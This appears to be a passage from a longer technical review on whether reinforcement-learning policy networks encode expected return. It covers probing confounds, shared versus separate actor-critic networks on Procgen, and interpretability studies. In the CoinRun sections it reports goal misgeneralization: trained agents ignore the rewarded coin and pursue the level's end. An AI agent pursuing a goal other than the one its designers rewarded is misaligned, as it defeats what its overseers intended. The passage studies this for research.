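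In the real recordings, the pseudosession test and both Fourier tests detected more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The permutation test detected fewer, but still more than chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. Shin and colleagues argue that the permutation test was too strict for their data. The better side always switched at the start of a block and blocks were about 40 trials long, so action values rose and fell at similar times in different sessions. A real value signal would therefore also correlate with action values from other sessions. The test results are good evidence that drift does not account for all the action-value signals.

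They were less successful with the policy confound. Depending on the area, 26–63% of the rats' action-value neurons correlated with the sum of the two values and 13–43% with the difference. A pure policy neuron should not correlate with the sum. But in this task the programmed reward probabilities of the two sides added to 0.84 in every block, so the estimated sum could change only with the rat's recent choices and rewards. A neuron that tracked recent rewards might therefore also correlate with the sum. Recordings from three monkeys, in a task that varied the values at random from trial to trial, showed a similar mixture of signals.

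In reports published alongside the paper by Shin and colleagues, the journal's reviewers doubted that such an analysis could separate policy from value at all. One pointed out that the variables are linearly dependent, because Q₁ is half the sum of the two action values plus half their difference. A neuron that encodes Q₁ could therefore equally be mixing state value and policy. The editor asked for a clear statement that this part of the paper was only a narrow rebuttal.

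### Testing a policy network

Drift is also a problem for probes on artificial networks. Successive frames of a game are similar and the expected return usually changes slowly, so 10,000 frames from 20 episodes provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent states. Testing the probe on new episodes may not be enough. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* warns that slow drift can produce false positives even with proper cross-validation, so it compares each real session with 1,000 pseudosessions. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent is to pair the activations from each episode with the returns from another, refit the probe and measure how well it predicts by chance.

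The policy confound is harder to avoid, because every policy network computes action probabilities. With an entropy bonus, the log-probabilities of a fully trained policy are proportional to its (soft) advantages. A probe that predicts advantage or action value from such a network may therefore be decoding the policy's output, or an early version of it in the hidden layers. The probe is evidence of anything more only if it predicts return better than the action distribution does.

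Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, provide a method for this kind of question. They train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline together with the activations, and then subtract the first score from the second. For a policy network, the check could run as follows:

1. Freeze the policy and save a few thousand states from many different episodes.
2. Restart the simulator from each state many times, force each action in turn and let the policy play on. The average returns are estimates of Q(s,a), and weighting them by the action probabilities gives V(s).
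3. Train a probe to predict these values from the log-probabilities of all the actions.
4. Train a second probe of the same type on the log-probabilities plus the hidden activations.
5. Compare their errors on new episodes, and compute the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes instead of single states.

The baseline should contain log-probabilities, not raw logits. The average logit has no effect on behaviour, so if it encodes V(s), that information goes beyond the action distribution and should be credited to the activations. The probes should also be able to learn nonlinear relationships. Otherwise the activations might improve predictions only because they contain a convenient transformation of the same probabilities.

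In the two-state task from the previous section, a fully trained policy goes left in both states, while the returns are 1 and 10. The best guess from the log-probabilities is 5.5, which is off by 4.5 in each state. The second probe can bring the error close to zero if the hidden layer distinguishes the two states; otherwise, the activations don't improve the guess. A lower error would not show that the network computed return, so the comparisons with the raw observation and an untrained network are still needed.

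*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a language model's hidden states to predict its sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. A simple summary of the model's output, its entropy, scored 0.727 as a predictor, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was statistically indistinguishable from the hidden-state probe's score. Adding hidden states to a combination of other predictors raised the combination's score from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain just included zero.

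Comparing a probe's score with a baseline's can also miss information that the probe adds. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) predicted whether at least one of six answers to a question would be correct. For the model Qwen, a hidden-state probe scored 0.877 and the entropy of the first token scored 0.879, but the two together beat entropy alone by 0.07, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.08. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, likewise found that hidden states and entropy together gave the best predictions of expected reward.

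If log-probabilities already reveal the advantages, activations cannot improve on them, even in a network that computes every advantage before choosing an action. A negative result for advantages therefore does not show that the network fails to compute them. State value is a better target because the action distribution often does not determine it.

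## Procgen agents with one network or two

On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games, the policy held more information about return when the actor and critic had separate networks than when they shared one. One might expect the opposite, because in a shared network, which many game-playing agents use, the critic's training directly shapes layers that the policy keeps after deployment, and a probe could plausibly read return from those layers.

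### What a shared trunk leaves behind

When the actor and critic share layers, Schulman and colleagues combine the parts of PPO into one objective, which the optimizer maximizes:

L = L_policy − c₁ (V(s) − V_target)² + c₂ H

L_policy is the clipped policy objective, H is the entropy of the action probabilities, and c₁ and c₂ are the weights on the value error and the entropy.

Suppose the trunk turns an observation into a vector of features h, and the value head computes V = w · h. The value error then changes the trunk's weights in proportion to

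2c₁ (V_target − V) × Jᵀw

where J holds the derivatives of the features with respect to those weights. If V is 4 and the target is 6, the step moves the features for this observation in the direction of w, so the next prediction is closer to 6. After many such steps, a weighted sum of the trunk's features predicts return about as well as the critic does.

Deleting the value head removes its weights w but leaves the trunk, because the policy head computes its logits from the same features h. The deployed policy therefore still computes everything the value head took as input, and a linear probe trained on h can find a good substitute for w. Since a probe on a shared trunk should succeed anyway, its success is weak evidence that the policy needed information about expected return.

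The policy head may ignore the value information in a shared trunk. In a trunk with two features, for example, the logits could depend only on the first and V only on the second. The value error would train the second feature, which would stay in the deployed network without affecting any action. Real trunks rarely separate features this cleanly, but an actor's behavior can differ from what its critic's estimates favor. One agent in the Procgen game CoinRun walks past the thing to which its critic assigns the highest value.

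Engineers share layers between the policy and the value function because it saves computation and because features trained for one objective may help the other. However, the two objectives can interfere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, warns that if the value error dominates, the shared features may predict value well but be poor for improving the policy. Sharing is still common, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, also had a shared trunk.

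With separate networks, the value error changes only the critic's weights, and c₁ no longer matters. The critic still affects the actor through the advantages, which change how the agent plays and therefore the observations it later trains on.

### Why the actor and the critic need different information

Procgen generates the levels of each game automatically, varying the layout, background and objects. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels and test it on new ones. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes two levels of the game Ninja that start with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs but have different backgrounds. The best action in both is to move right, towards a goal worth 10. A PPO agent reached the goal in 24 steps in one level and 50 in the other. With a discount factor of 0.999, the values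 of the two starting states are about 9.76 and 9.51.

The opening screen doesn't show how long a level is. If two levels differ in length, a critic can predict both values correctly only if it recognizes each level, for example from its background, and has memorized how long it takes. An actor can ignore the background and move right in both. The critic of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels gave the shorter of two such levels a higher value.

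Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use an imaginary assembly line to make the argument precise. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each one. A correct decision earns a higher reward than a mistake. The episode ends as soon as the agent accepts a defective part, or otherwise after the last part. Levels differ in the specifications, number and order of the parts.

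They call a representation optimal if it uses the fewest distinct codes that let a network reach its lowest possible loss. The actor's optimal representation has two codes, one for when the agent should accept the part and one for when it should reject it. The critic needs a code for each possible value. If a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0 and γ is 0.9, the best policy earns 1 for every part, so V is 1 with one part left, 1.9 with two and 2.71 with three. The critic's codes therefore encode the number of parts left and carry no information about whether the current one is defective.

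An actor that could see only the critic's codes would have to treat good and defective parts alike. Garcin and colleagues conclude that it should reject everything, to avoid ending the episode early. If half the parts are defective, rejecting everything earns 1.36 on average from a line of three, compared with 2.71 for the best policy. If only a fifth are defective, accepting everything is better on such a short line, but it earns only 1.79. Conversely, if defects are equally likely everywhere, the actor's two codes contain no information about how many parts are left, so no probe could read return from them.

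The conflict comes from requiring the fewest possible codes. Six codes, one for each combination of "accept" or "reject" with one, two or three remaining parts, would serve both the actor and the critic. A trunk with hundreds of features has room for both kinds of information. A small shared network may have to do one job worse to do the other well, but real networks don't necessarily discard information that their task doesn't require.

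In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave the critic the current level's number but left the actor unchanged. The better of their two designs raised average normalized return on unseen levels by 40.8% across the 16 Procgen games. Knowing the level helped the critic, but the actor did better without that information.

Their explanation uses a simpler task, in which three actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in one environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in another. If the agent chooses each action equally often and both environments are equally common, a critic that cannot distinguish the environments predicts 0.55. The worst action in the first environment then gets an advantage of +0.25, while the best action in the second gets −0.15. A critic that can distinguish them predicts 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, so the same two actions get advantages of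 −0.1 and +0.2. The average update is the same with either critic, but the course of learning can differ a great deal.

### Measuring what each network holds

Garcin and colleagues tested whether trained networks differ in the way the assembly line suggests. They trained agents on all 16 games with three algorithms, each in a shared and a separate version:

- **PPO.** In the separate version, the value error never touches the actor's layers.
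- **Phasic policy gradient (PPG).** Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, train the policy and the critic as separate networks but give the policy network a value head of its own. After every 32 rounds of policy training, an auxiliary phase trains this head and the layers below it on the data from all 32 rounds. A penalty keeps the action probabilities close to what they were.
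- **Delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG).** Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use a shared network and train it to predict returns only in the auxiliary phases. Between these phases, a penalty holds the value predictions steady while the policy learns.

An actor with its own network can therefore still be trained to predict value. In PPG, the auxiliary value head only serves to train the policy's features, and both it and the critic can be removed at deployment. Of the three separate versions, only PPO can be used to test whether return information appears in an actor that never had to predict value.

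Garcin and colleagues trained each agent for 25 million steps on 200 levels, then recorded a large batch of steps as it played those levels and sampled 4,096 of them. For each sampled step they had the screen image, the features that each network computed from it, the level, the action and the discounted return to the end of the episode. They computed the returns from the rewards the agent actually received, so the critic's errors did not affect the measurement.

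Instead of training a probe, they estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; V) = H(Z) + H(V) − H(Z, V)

Here Z stands for the features, V for the returns and H for entropy. The estimator uses the three nearest neighbours of each sampled step. If steps with similar features also tend to have similar returns, the estimate is high. Garcin and colleagues tried other numbers of neighbours and other distance measures and got broadly the same results.

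For PPO, the features of the separate networks differed from those of the shared trunk as follows:

| Information in the features about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Return | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two steps are successive | −96% | +324% |

These results mostly match the assembly line example. The critic's features carry more information about the level and about how one step leads to the next, as expected if value depends on what is still to come. The actor's features carry more information about actions and almost none about whether two steps are successive. Similarly, on the assembly line, knowing that the agent should accept the current part gives no information about the next one.

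The 37% figure is unexpected. The separate actor was not trained to predict value, yet its features held more information about return than those of a trunk trained directly on the value error.

### Where the extra information came from

An actor's features can hold more information about return because the network extracts more of it from the screen, or because the screen contains more to extract. To distinguish these explanations, Garcin and colleagues divided the information in the features by the information in the observations. The shared trunk extracted 89.3% of the available information about return and the separate actor 90.1%, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points, which is not a significant difference. The change was in the observations, which carried more information about return when the networks were separate.

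By a rough calculation, richer observations account for nearly all of the actor's gain. The actor's information rose by 37% while the fraction it extracted barely changed, so the observations must have carried about 36% more. The separate critic extracted 93.7%, slightly more than the shared trunk. Together with the richer observations, this predicts a rise of about 42% for the critic, close to the measured 41%, so most of the critic's gain also came from the observations. The match is only approximate because these figures are averages over games.

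The separate actor extracted 52.3% of the information about levels, compared with 65.2% for the shared trunk and 88.4% for the separate critic. Separating the networks made the actor less specific to its training levels but not noticeably worse at extracting information about return.

Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations for how a separate critic could affect what the actor holds:

- The critic's advantages steer the policy towards situations that are informative about value, so more of this information reaches the actor's input.
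- The advantages teach the actor to extract value information, even though it has no value head.

The stable fraction counts against the second explanation. The researchers also trained the critic with an additional objective, MICo, which arranges its features according to differences in value. In most cases, the observations then carried more information about return. The fraction that the PPO actor extracted rose from 90.1% to 93.9%, again not a significant change. They conclude that the second explanation appears to be wrong, at least for PPO. They couldn't test it for PPG and DCPG, where the actor learns about value directly.

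The evidence doesn't rule out a modest effect of this kind. Given the standard errors, the true difference between the shared trunk and the separate actor could plausibly range from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 10. The fractions are also uncertain. A Procgen image consists of 12,288 numbers, and the estimator sometimes finds less information in the images than in the features computed from them, which is impossible. Garcin and colleagues cap the resulting fractions at 100%.

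It is also uncertain whether the critic steers the policy, because a change in skill can make observations more informative about return. If an agent never wins, its return is always 0 and nothing on the screen can help predict it. Once the agent wins in some situations and loses in others, the screen predicts the return. The separate PPO agents scored higher than the shared ones, so some of the extra information may reflect better play. The MICo experiment is evidence that better play isn't the full explanation, because it tended to make agents worse while making their observations more informative about return.

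Separate PPO also had a different training schedule. The shared network made three passes over each batch of data for both objectives, while the separate actor made one pass and the separate critic nine. The comparison therefore measures the effect of separate networks and a better-trained critic together. The second network's extra parameters are a less likely explanation for the better scores, because separate PPO also beat a shared network with four times its parameters.

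The value error never reached this actor's layers, yet they held about nine tenths of the return information that the estimator found on the screen. That is encouraging for reading return from a policy deployed without its critic. But all the agents trained with a critic, whose advantages may have led them to informative situations. Agents trained by plain REINFORCE or evolution strategies might not reach the same situations, and Garcin and colleagues did not test any.

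The nine-tenths figure also needs a comparison with an untrained network. An earlier experiment, reported in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, shows that structure in a trained network can be misleading. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a robot gripper to pick up objects, using an actor and critic with a shared trunk. They reduced the trunk's activations in three successful episodes to three dimensions and coloured each step by its reward. Steps with similar rewards lay close together.

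The same pattern appeared in networks with random weights when their input was a compact code from an autoencoder, a network trained beforehand to compress camera images, but not when their input was the raw images. Some of the structure therefore came from the input. Procgen agents receive raw images, so an untrained copy might hold much less than 90% in a form the nearest-neighbour estimator can detect, but this has to be measured.

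This measure would also be high for features that encode only where and when a step occurred, not how well the agent is doing. The sample contained about 20 steps per training level, all from even-numbered time steps, so many of a step's nearest neighbours may come from the same level or even the same episode and have similar returns. Level identity can't fully explain the separate actor's result, however, because its information about levels fell while its information about return rose.

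None of these numbers shows whether the policy uses information about return, because mutual information would be the same even if the policy head ignored every feature that predicts return.

### Does learning about value help the actor?

If policies need an estimate of return, training them to predict it might help. Cobbe and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Raileanu and Fergus about whether it does, although both tested on Procgen.

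Cobbe and colleagues found that PPG learned faster than a well-tuned PPO agent in nearly every Procgen game. They argue that the actor benefits from features trained on value, as long as value training doesn't interfere with the policy at every step. Two of their other experiments support this. Performance suffered when auxiliary phases came too often, and a single-network version of PPG did almost as well as the usual one, although the value error could change its shared layers only during auxiliary phases.

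Raileanu and Fergus also compared PPO with shared and separate networks and concluded that sharing is critical in Procgen. They describe the results with separate networks as drastically worse, with no sign of progress in many games. They suggest that the policy gradient is too sparse and noisy to train a network to interpret images, while the value error provides a denser signal.

But they also think the actor learns the wrong things from this signal. To predict value in the Ninja levels, a shared network has to learn that one background means a short level and another means a long one. The policy may then come to rely on backgrounds and fail on new levels. Their evidence comes from six PPO agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels. As predicted, agents trained on more levels scored better on new levels and had larger value errors. This doesn't establish the cause, because adding levels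 makes memorization harder and gives the policy more varied practice, which could produce both effects even if value training did no harm.

On one Ninja level, the value predicted by the agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line during the episode, as the true value did, while the prediction of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. The first agent had apparently learned how many steps were left in the level, which the screen alone does not show. The second agent played better on new levels even though its critic was less accurate. Moon and colleagues found a related effect in PPG's separate critic. With more training levels, a weight change that improved the critic's prediction for one state was less likely to help with others, which they interpret as memorization.

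The danger, then, is in information about particular levels. Garcin and colleagues prove a limit on how much it can matter. If returns lie between −D/2 and D/2, the difference between the agent's average return on the training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² × I(Z; L) / n)

where n is the number of training levels and I(Z; L) is the information in the actor's features about the level. If the features carry none, the difference can't be positive. For a game that pays up to 10, with 200 training levels, the limit is about 4.6 even when the features identify every level perfectly.

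They then split the information about return into two parts:

I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V)]

The first term is the information the features carry about return when the level is already known, such as whether an enemy is about to hit the agent. The bracketed term is the information that comes from recognizing the level, such as the link between a black background and a short route. Value training can strengthen either one. If it mainly strengthens the second, the actor learns to recognize its training levels.

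Garcin and colleagues argue that the variety of the data determines which features a network learns for predicting returns. A few accidental cues may be enough to predict returns in a small batch, but features that work across many levels are more useful in a large one. In their experiments, shared PPO learned from 16,384 steps at a time, while PPG's auxiliary phase combined 32 such batches, or about 524,000 steps.

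To test this, they varied the amount of data in PPG's auxiliary phase. The agent's performance and the actor's information about return increased only when value training used large, varied batches. Information about levels increased mainly because of the additional weight updates. *PPG Reloaded*, a 2023 study of why PPG works, had already found that data diversity and the penalty on changes to the policy were the important factors, and that infrequent auxiliary phases were not essential.

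This explains how PPG can gain from value training while shared PPO loses from it, but it doesn't explain the conflicting results for separate PPO, which did much worse than shared PPO in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments and better in Garcin and colleagues'. The training schedule may be responsible. Cobbe and colleagues found with PPG that one pass over the data was nearly optimal for the policy, while additional value training usually helped. Garcin and colleagues gave their separate networks this kind of schedule. If a separate actor and critic both made three passes, the actor would get too much training and the critic too little.

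The benefit of value training also doesn't seem to come from learning about value specifically. Garcin and colleagues added a different auxiliary task, training the actor's features to predict how the game changes from one step to the next. This improved PPG and DCPG, but generally reduced the information about return in the actor's features. In DCPG, the fraction extracted fell from 92.3% to 80.9%, although the first figure has a standard error of 7 points. Garcin and colleagues suggest that actors benefit from learning any information that applies across levels.

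A PPG policy contains information about return because it was trained to predict return. That training also makes it play better, but the improvement may come from the features it learns along the way. To predict return, a network has to find enemies, obstacles and goals in an image, and the policy can use those features to choose actions without combining them into an estimate of return.

### Predicting advantage instead of value

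Raileanu and Fergus proposed a different way to give the actor a dense training signal. Their algorithm, decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), also has two networks. The critic learns V as usual. The policy network has one head for the action probabilities and another trained to predict the advantage of the chosen action, with targets computed from the critic's predictions. In the Ninja levels, moving right has a similar advantage whether the goal is 24 or 50 steps away, so predicting it depends little on recognizing the level.

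A second version, IDAAC, is designed to remove information about time from the policy's features. A third network, the discriminator, receives the features of two observations from the same episode and predicts which came first. The policy network learns to make this prediction as uncertain as possible. In a game where reward comes only at the goal, this should also make return harder to predict from the features, because return depends largely on how many steps are left.

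With PPO's score set to 100 on both kinds of level, the results were:

| | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Raileanu and Fergus write that their methods beat all others on both kinds of level, but their own scores put PPG ahead on the training levels. The pattern suits their argument all the same: the actor that learned about value did best on familiar levels, and the actors that learned about advantage did best on new ones. Suppressing information about time cost IDAAC nothing, which suggests that the policy could manage without it. (The discriminator is only one test, however, and another model might still find the order of the observations in the features.)

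Two variants of DAAC, tested on four games, did worse than DAAC on both training levels and new ones. One kept the separate networks but had the policy network predict value instead of advantage. The other added an advantage head to ordinary PPO with a shared trunk. These comparisons suggest that predicting advantage is a better extra task for the actor than predicting value, but they don't show that a separate actor needs an extra task.

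Garcin and colleagues' PPO agent with separate actor and critic networks worked well without an advantage head, and adding one made no noticeable difference to performance. It also didn't remove information about return from the actor, which extracted 96.9% of what was available with the head and 90.1% without it, not a significant difference. Features that help predict advantage can also help predict return. For example, a feature that detects a nearby enemy helps predict both the advantage of jumping and whether the agent will survive.

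In *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers*, van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa (2026) used DAAC outside games, to train an agent that solves numerical optimization problems by switching between four existing methods. At each decision, the agent picks a method and how long to run it. They wanted the policy to work on new problems, so they chose separate networks, citing Raileanu and Fergus's argument that a shared representation would overfit. On 100 new problems, the agent reached more of its targets than any of the four methods alone, except at the smallest budgets.

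The policy and value networks share no weights, and the advantage head is used only during training. A deployed agent needs one pass through the policy network per decision, but training to predict advantage still shaped that network's layers. Predicting return from those layers would show little unless compared with predicting it from the input, because the agent's observations include the best result so far and the fraction of the budget already used. Van der Schelling and colleagues note that the return depends strongly on how far the run has progressed.

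## A CoinRun agent that walks past what its critic values most

Even when value training shapes a policy's own layers, the policy may act against the critic's estimates. Langosco, Koch and colleagues found an example in CoinRun, a Procgen game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Nothing else gives reward, so the value of a state depends only on how likely the agent is to reach the coin and how long it will take.

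In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. An agent could therefore earn the same reward by going to the coin, going to the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested it in levels with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

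### Testing the critic

To test whether the critic ignored the coin too, Langosco and colleagues averaged its output over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimated value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

An average can hide a weak response, so the researchers also measured how strongly each pixel affected the critic's output. The end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did, but they concede that the coin may still matter somewhat.

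In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish an agent that heads for the wall from one that only moves right. With a solid wall, both would end up pressed against it. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through every time. In the typical episode they show, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin lies in training. The agent kept moving right as the estimate fell. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

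The critic's estimate was also a poor forecast, because an agent that has missed the coin and keeps moving right has a true expected return of about zero at the wall.

### What the shared trunk implies

According to the paper's appendix, the actor and critic shared a convolutional network. The features that produced the critic's peak value at the wall were therefore available to the policy head and would remain in the deployed policy. A probe trained to match the critic would probably find the same peak. But the agent walked past the wall all 114 times, so the peak would be a poor guide to the agent's goal.

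It is harder to say whether the policy used any information about value. Langosco and colleagues argue that an actor consistent with the critic would stay at the wall or return to it, but a high state value is not in itself a reason to stay. At the fork in the first section, the room on the right has a value of 10 because the agent is about to collect the reward and finish. In CoinRun, value was high near the wall during training because the coin was another step or two to the right. An actor that relied on this estimate might well keep moving right until it had gone through the wall.

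The agent's failure to turn back is better evidence, but the agent could not easily have detected the drop in value. Its network had no memory and received one frame at a time, so it could not compare the current value estimate with the previous one. To turn back, the agent would have had to infer from a single image that the states to its left were better.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, define a policy that does follow a value function. For each legal move a, it finds the next position s′ₐ, asks the value head for an estimate v(s′ₐ), and chooses moves with probability

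π_v(a|s) = exp(v(s′ₐ)) / Σ_b exp(v(s′_b))

They applied this to AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself and searching ahead. AlphaZero can simulate the next position using the rules of the game. The CoinRun policy has no simulator, and PPO never trained it to choose actions that increase the critic's output while playing.

PPO did train the policy on advantages computed from the critic's estimates. Suppose the agent will reach the coin in 10 steps if it keeps moving right. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, the state is worth about 9.91. If the critic is accurate, a step to the right has a residual of 0 and a step to the left has one of about −0.02, because it delays the coin by two steps. The actor learned from such differences to prefer right to left in the training levels, but none of those levels had anything beyond the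 wall. If training had continued with a permeable wall, the drop in the critic's estimate would at first have made the agent less likely to go through it, but the drop has no such effect on a frozen policy.

AlphaZero's policy and value heads also share a network and can disagree. Grupen and colleagues found tic-tac-toe positions in which the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The training loss penalises errors in each output but doesn't require the two to agree. The value errors were largest in positions AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training, and the far side of the wall was equally unfamiliar to the CoinRun agent.

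Grupen and colleagues trained another version from random starting positions. Its value head made almost no large errors, but its policy still differed considerably from π_v. Part of this difference comes from their measure, because π_v is never very decisive. AlphaZero's values lie between −1 and 1, so with one winning move and eight losing ones, π_v chooses the winning move only 48% of the time, even with a perfect value head. A policy that always chose the winning move would therefore count as disagreeing with π_v.

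The CoinRun actor may also have had its own way of comparing actions, perhaps even its own estimate of return, which generalised differently from the critic's. The agent's going through the wall doesn't rule that out. But the experiment does show that a critic's estimate doesn't reliably indicate what the policy pursues, even when both use the same features. Langosco and colleagues add that such differences between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function.

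### Features that feed both outputs

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had already examined the internals of a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Its actor and critic shared every layer except the last, which turned 512 hidden units into one value estimate and nine action logits. The researchers focused on the third of the agent's five convolutional layers, where they found the clearest features.

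Their method, integrated gradients, increases a layer's activations from zero to their actual levels and divides the resulting change in the value estimate among them according to how much each contributed. They grouped channels with similar patterns of contributions and found features that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies. Coins usually raised the estimate and enemies usually lowered it.

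They then edited the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received a particular feature, and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The agent failed this often because of each hazard:

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Without the buzzsaw feature | Without the feature for enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaws | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemies moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
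| Enemies moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |

So the features that Hilton and colleagues had found through their effect on value also affected the agent's actions. But this doesn't show that the policy used the value estimate. The edit hid buzzsaws from both the policy and the critic, so an agent that jumped over buzzsaws without estimating its return would have failed in the same way. The edit was also incomplete. The original agent failed because of buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels when they were invisible on the screen, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them.

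The simple last layer allows a more direct test. Let h be the 512 hidden units, w the weights that turn them into the value estimate, and uₐ the weights for the logit of action a. Adding cw to h, for a small positive c, raises the value estimate by c(w · w) and the logit of each action by c(uₐ · w). If uₐ · w is the same for every action, the probabilities don't change. If it is larger for "jump" than for the other actions, raising the value estimate this way makes jumping more likely. Hilton and colleagues published the weights, so anyone can run this test and compare w with random directions. The test covers only the last layer, though. Earlier layers could use an estimate of return to compute other features that the logits depend on.

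Two mistakes by the network are close to natural experiments. In one frame, it mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, and its estimated chance of success fell from 94% to 85%. In another, it mistook a yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%. Neither mistake affected the agent's behaviour, which Hilton and colleagues attribute to each lasting only a single step.

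The second mistake also suggests this critic responded to coins, whereas in Langosco and colleagues' test the coin made no discernible difference. The two teams trained different networks on slightly different versions of the game. Coins and long walls also appear together at the end of every normal level, so training doesn't determine how much each should contribute to the value estimate. Hilton and colleagues give an example in which the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions give the same estimates until someone moves the coin.

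When the coin is moved, Hilton and colleagues' agent also runs past it to the end of the level. The agent's coin feature raises the value estimate in normal levels, but the policy has not learned to seek coins.

### Replications and tests of what the policy uses

Later replications confirmed the behaviour but did not repeat the tests of the critic. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a script that moved right and jumped at random. They think the agent's small lead may come from avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right wall while the coin was in plain view behind it. Because the wall was solid, this fits both a policy that moves right and one that seeks the wall, so the permeable wall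 was needed to distinguish them.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on where the coin appears in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved results by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the policy's features contain information about the coin. They trained a helper program to decide when an expert should take over from a CoinRun agent. A helper given the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper given only the features from the agent's penultimate layer called the expert 6.1% of the time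 when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second helper tended to call the expert near ledges, regardless of where the coin was.

They conclude that the agent's features don't capture the coin. The evidence is indirect, because ledges may have been useful enough that the second helper didn't use information about the coin. A probe trained to detect coins would be a better test. But if they are right, these features also limit a probe for return. When the coin has been moved, the return depends on whether the agent's path happens to cross it, so a probe could predict return well in the training levels and fail in levels with a moved coin.

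An agent's behaviour can look value-based whether or not its network estimates returns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, then let them choose between pairs of objects in new mazes. They used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, but an agent that estimates returns could have the same scores as one that is just drawn to crosses.

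In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) intervened on another of Langosco and colleagues' agents to find out what its policy responds to. The agent had been trained to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze. In a middle layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations of these channels with activations from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at a key junction in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The policy therefore used these channels largely to locate the cheese.

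A similar test for return would swap value-related activations between states with different expected returns, and use swaps between states with equal returns as the control. One failed intervention would not show that the policy doesn't use expected return. Mini and colleagues also recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If they had tried only the addition, they might have concluded that the policy didn't use information about the cheese.

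## Reading value from agents that play Pong and Dota 2

In the CoinRun agents, training the critic also shaped the layers that the policy used. Testing whether a policy encodes value without that influence requires an actor with its own network. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues probed such an actor in an exploratory study of Pong agents, posted on the forum LessWrong. They expected it to encode value because they thought a policy network would probably need some representation of value to choose actions.

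The agents trained with PPO, first against themselves and then against a mix of themselves and earlier versions. Most of the study concerns one agent, the most capable of those with separate convolutional networks for the actor and the critic.

### A probe without value labels

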